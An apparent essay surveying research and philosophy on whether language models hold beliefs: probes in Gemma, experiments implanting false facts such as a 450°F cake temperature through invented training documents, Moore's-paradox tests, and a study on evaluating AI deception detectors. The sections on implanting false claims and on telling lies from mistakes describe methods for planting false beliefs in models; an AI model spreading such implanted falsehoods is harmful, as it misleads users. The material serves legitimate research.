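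### Falsehood and impossibility

Some researchers now ask whether models distinguish false statements from impossible ones. Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the internal states that different kinds of sentences produce in models such as GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. The experiment paired, for example, commonplace sentences with improbable ones, and improbable sentences with impossible ones. The university concludes that models do understand the world on a basic level.

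Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, gives answers that don't match its internal states. An exploratory test in 2026 gave it five sentences on each of 15 topics: a truth, an ordinary falsehood, an improbable claim, a meaningless sentence and a necessary falsehood. In its answers, the model labelled 12 of the 15 ordinary falsehoods "contradiction". Yet a probe for impossibility separated necessary from ordinary falsehoods perfectly, even on topics the probe wasn't trained on. A probe for truth separated necessary falsehoods from truths, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but it couldn't separate them from ordinary falsehoods, scoring 0.20.

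We might describe the first probe's success by saying that the model believes the ordinary falsehoods are possible. We would then expect the model not to call them contradictions, but it does so for 12 of the 15. A description of the probe alone implies nothing about the model's answers. The evidence that the model contains the information is stronger than the evidence that it uses it, and it comes from one small model.

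The result is also a problem for the idea that all of a model's beliefs can be read from a single scale running from true to false. In Gemma's activations, impossible statements were closer to meaningless sentences, whereas we might expect such a scale to place them at the false end, beyond ordinary falsehoods. A probe for truth could therefore work well on claims about cities and ovens but still misread claims like "17 is not prime".

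### Implanting a false fact

In the cake temperature case, researchers know which falsehood the model learned and how. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The most absurd included the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

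They compared three methods. The first was a persuasive system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before a conversation. The second changed selected parameters to replace one answer with another. The third trained the model on the 40,000 invented documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

To find out how far a false claim affected the models' other answers, the researchers gave them tasks that did not mention it. For the claim about cakes, a model had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, classified each answer as fitting the false claim, fitting the truth, or ambiguous, and the researchers left out the ambiguous ones.

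| Method | Does the false claim affect related answers? | Does it survive challenges? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt | Usually | Often not |
| Altered parameters | Seldom | No |
| Invented documents | Usually | Usually, unless the claim is absurd |

If we say that a model believes cakes are baked at 450°F, we expect it to use that temperature when it writes code for an oven, and perhaps to set a larger budget because hotter ovens wear out sooner. We have much less reason to expect either if we say only that the model has learned to continue documents about cakes. The belief attribution therefore lets us predict something that a bare description of the training does not.

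The advantage is smaller than it looks, because Slocum and colleagues based the invented documents on a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true, including supporting reasoning and possible consequences. Some of the indirect answers may therefore have been close to text from the training. But other effects were further from that text. For example, models trained on the false law of gravity changed their estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

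The tasks also fail to distinguish believing a claim from going along with it, since prompting the models worked about as well as training them on documents. The difference appeared when the researchers told the models that someone had trained them on something false and asked them to answer "according to what you actually believe". Prompted models often dropped the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it. In four-turn arguments with Claude 4 Sonnet, the document-trained models often defended the claim with details from the invented documents. Their internal representations of plausible false claims also resembled those of genuine knowledge.

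*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt? (2026)* trained a model to treat any facts placed in a marked part of its prompt as true. It used documents written as if the facts in that part were true, with 200 to 500 documents for each fact. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still gave way under repeated challenge more than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

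Resistance to challenge is an ambiguous sign of belief, though. A baker who had read 40,000 documents that gave 450°F as the temperature for baking a cake would have good reason to distrust one critic. But if no number of burnt cakes could change her mind, her conviction would look more like a fixed response than a belief. Resistance helps to show that a model isn't merely playing along, but it doesn't show that the model weighs evidence.

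Belief attributions can also fail to predict how a model behaves across tasks. The model trained on the inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers asked what was wrong with a text that stated it. Neither "it believes the law" nor "it doesn't believe the law" predicts both results. The model's training history explains the results better, because it had learned the false law from invented documents and the true one from a vast amount of ordinary text. But we could not have predicted from that history which law each task would bring out.

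### What models make of a speaker's beliefs

The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that a sentence like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that by asserting that it is raining, the speaker presents herself as believing it, and she then denies that she does. If she reads "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it, the oddness disappears.

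*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 language models recognise this. The researchers built sentences from 200 simple claims and asked the models whether a speaker called Robin made sense when she said them. They tested models that could write out their reasoning before answering with this feature on and off. Overall, the models accepted Moore's kind of sentence more often than a contradiction and less often than an ordinary sentence, as people do. The next table shows how many percentage points acceptance rose or fell when Robin was reading from a worksheet.

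| Robin's sentence | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's kind, with the first half on the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| Ordinary | +6 | +15 |
| Moore's kind, with neither half on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

The models might have worked out what Robin was committing herself to, or they might have remembered what philosophers have written about the paradox. Both explanations fit the table. To tell them apart, Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations to each model and asked what Robin would say in each. They also asked in which situations she might have said Moore's kind of sentence. If a model answers the second question by reasoning about the speaker, its two sets of answers should match.

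Usually they did not. With reasoning on, the models in each family accepted the sentence in between 27% and 58% of the situations in which, by their own account, Robin would not have said it. In one situation, for example, she has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but doesn't believe that it is. Several models indicated that she would call it unsafe, then accepted "It is safe, but I don't believe that" as something she might say there. Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, although they warn that written reasoning may not show what produced an answer.

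If we attribute to a model the belief that speakers must believe what they assert, we predict that its two sets of answers will match. Knowing that its training included philosophy gives us no reason to expect this. The attribution was again more informative than the description of the training, but it was wrong for most of the models.

This experiment tests how models interpret *Robin's* beliefs. Davidson held that nobody can have beliefs without the concept of belief, so on his view a model's failure here would be evidence that it has no beliefs at all. But if two-year-olds can have beliefs before they understand other people's mistakes, as Roskies argued, a model might fail this test and still have beliefs, such as the belief that it is raining.

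### Role-play and changes of context

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) need to know what models believe to tell lies from mistakes. They take a pragmatic view based on Dennett's intentional stance, crediting a system with a belief to the extent that this helps predict its behaviour. For example, if a programmer notices that Google's Gemini "thinks" he is using one software tool when he is using another, he can correct this in the prompt and get the code he wants.

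They also explain why this method works less well for models than for animals. We can often infer what an animal believes from what it does, because we know roughly what it wants. With a model, we are usually unsure of both its beliefs and its goals. And if a model's only actions are its words, we can't tell from two contradictory answers which one it believes. We might learn more from a model that also runs software, because what it does could contradict what it has written.

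The belief we attribute may also change with the prompt. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and compared this with prompts from a collection that researchers use to test models for lying. In one of those prompts, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini responded by describing the agent's rigid posture, as if it were writing fiction.

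When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always dropped roles like the agent's. They found it much harder to get Gemini to stop identifying itself as Qwen. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so they doubt that it was merely obeying its prompt. They think it is better to say that the prompt changed Gemini's beliefs about its own identity. If so, Gemini was not lying when it said it was Qwen, even though the claim was false.

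This is a favourable case for belief attribution. Both prompts gave the model an identity, so we can't predict which one it would give up just from the fact that the prompt assigned it a role. We can predict this if we say that the model believes it is Qwen in one case and is playing an agent in the other. Smith and colleagues found further support when they asked several models how plausible the prompts were as real instructions, and the models rated the Qwen prompts as far more plausible than the fictional scenarios. Predicting the difference from plausibility alone would still require knowing what the model treats as plausible, which is close to knowing what else it believes.

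Philosophers disagree about how much such cases show. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether models represent the world and whether they are disposed to act as beliefs and desires require. They reject several sceptical arguments about representation, including the argument that a system whose only input is text cannot understand prompts about the world. They are more cautious about action, which depends mainly on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to count as pursuing goals. They find the way models play games suggestive but not decisive evidence.

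Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman approach the question as interpretationists, so they don't require a believer to be conscious or to have a particular inner state for each belief. If a belief makes good sense of what the model does, it wouldn't count against that belief if a probe failed to find it. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that the theory attributes mental states to artificial systems too freely. McGregor and colleagues' proof, which applies even to thermostats, makes this a serious worry, so interpretationists have to explain why some interpretations are better than others.

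David Chalmers avoids part of the dispute with the term "quasi-belief". Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p, whether or not it really has beliefs. According to the news site The Decoder, he thinks people increasingly explain AI systems in terms of beliefs and desires, as they explain one another. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers also argues that the quasi-beliefs belong to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware.

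This proposal fits Gemini's answers. In one conversation something quasi-believes that it is Qwen, and in another something quasi-believes that it is Gemini. The two no more contradict each other than two people with different opinions do.

An interpreter has a great deal of freedom in attributing quasi-beliefs. If a model answers "450°F" in one conversation and "350°F" in the next, the interpreter can attribute a separate quasi-belief in each conversation and never be wrong. Someone who widens the content of a frog's state to cover each new trigger can never be wrong either. To explain anything, the interpreter has to settle on a quasi-belief early in a conversation and use it to predict a later answer, such as the model's estimate of how much a bakery will need to spend on its ovens.
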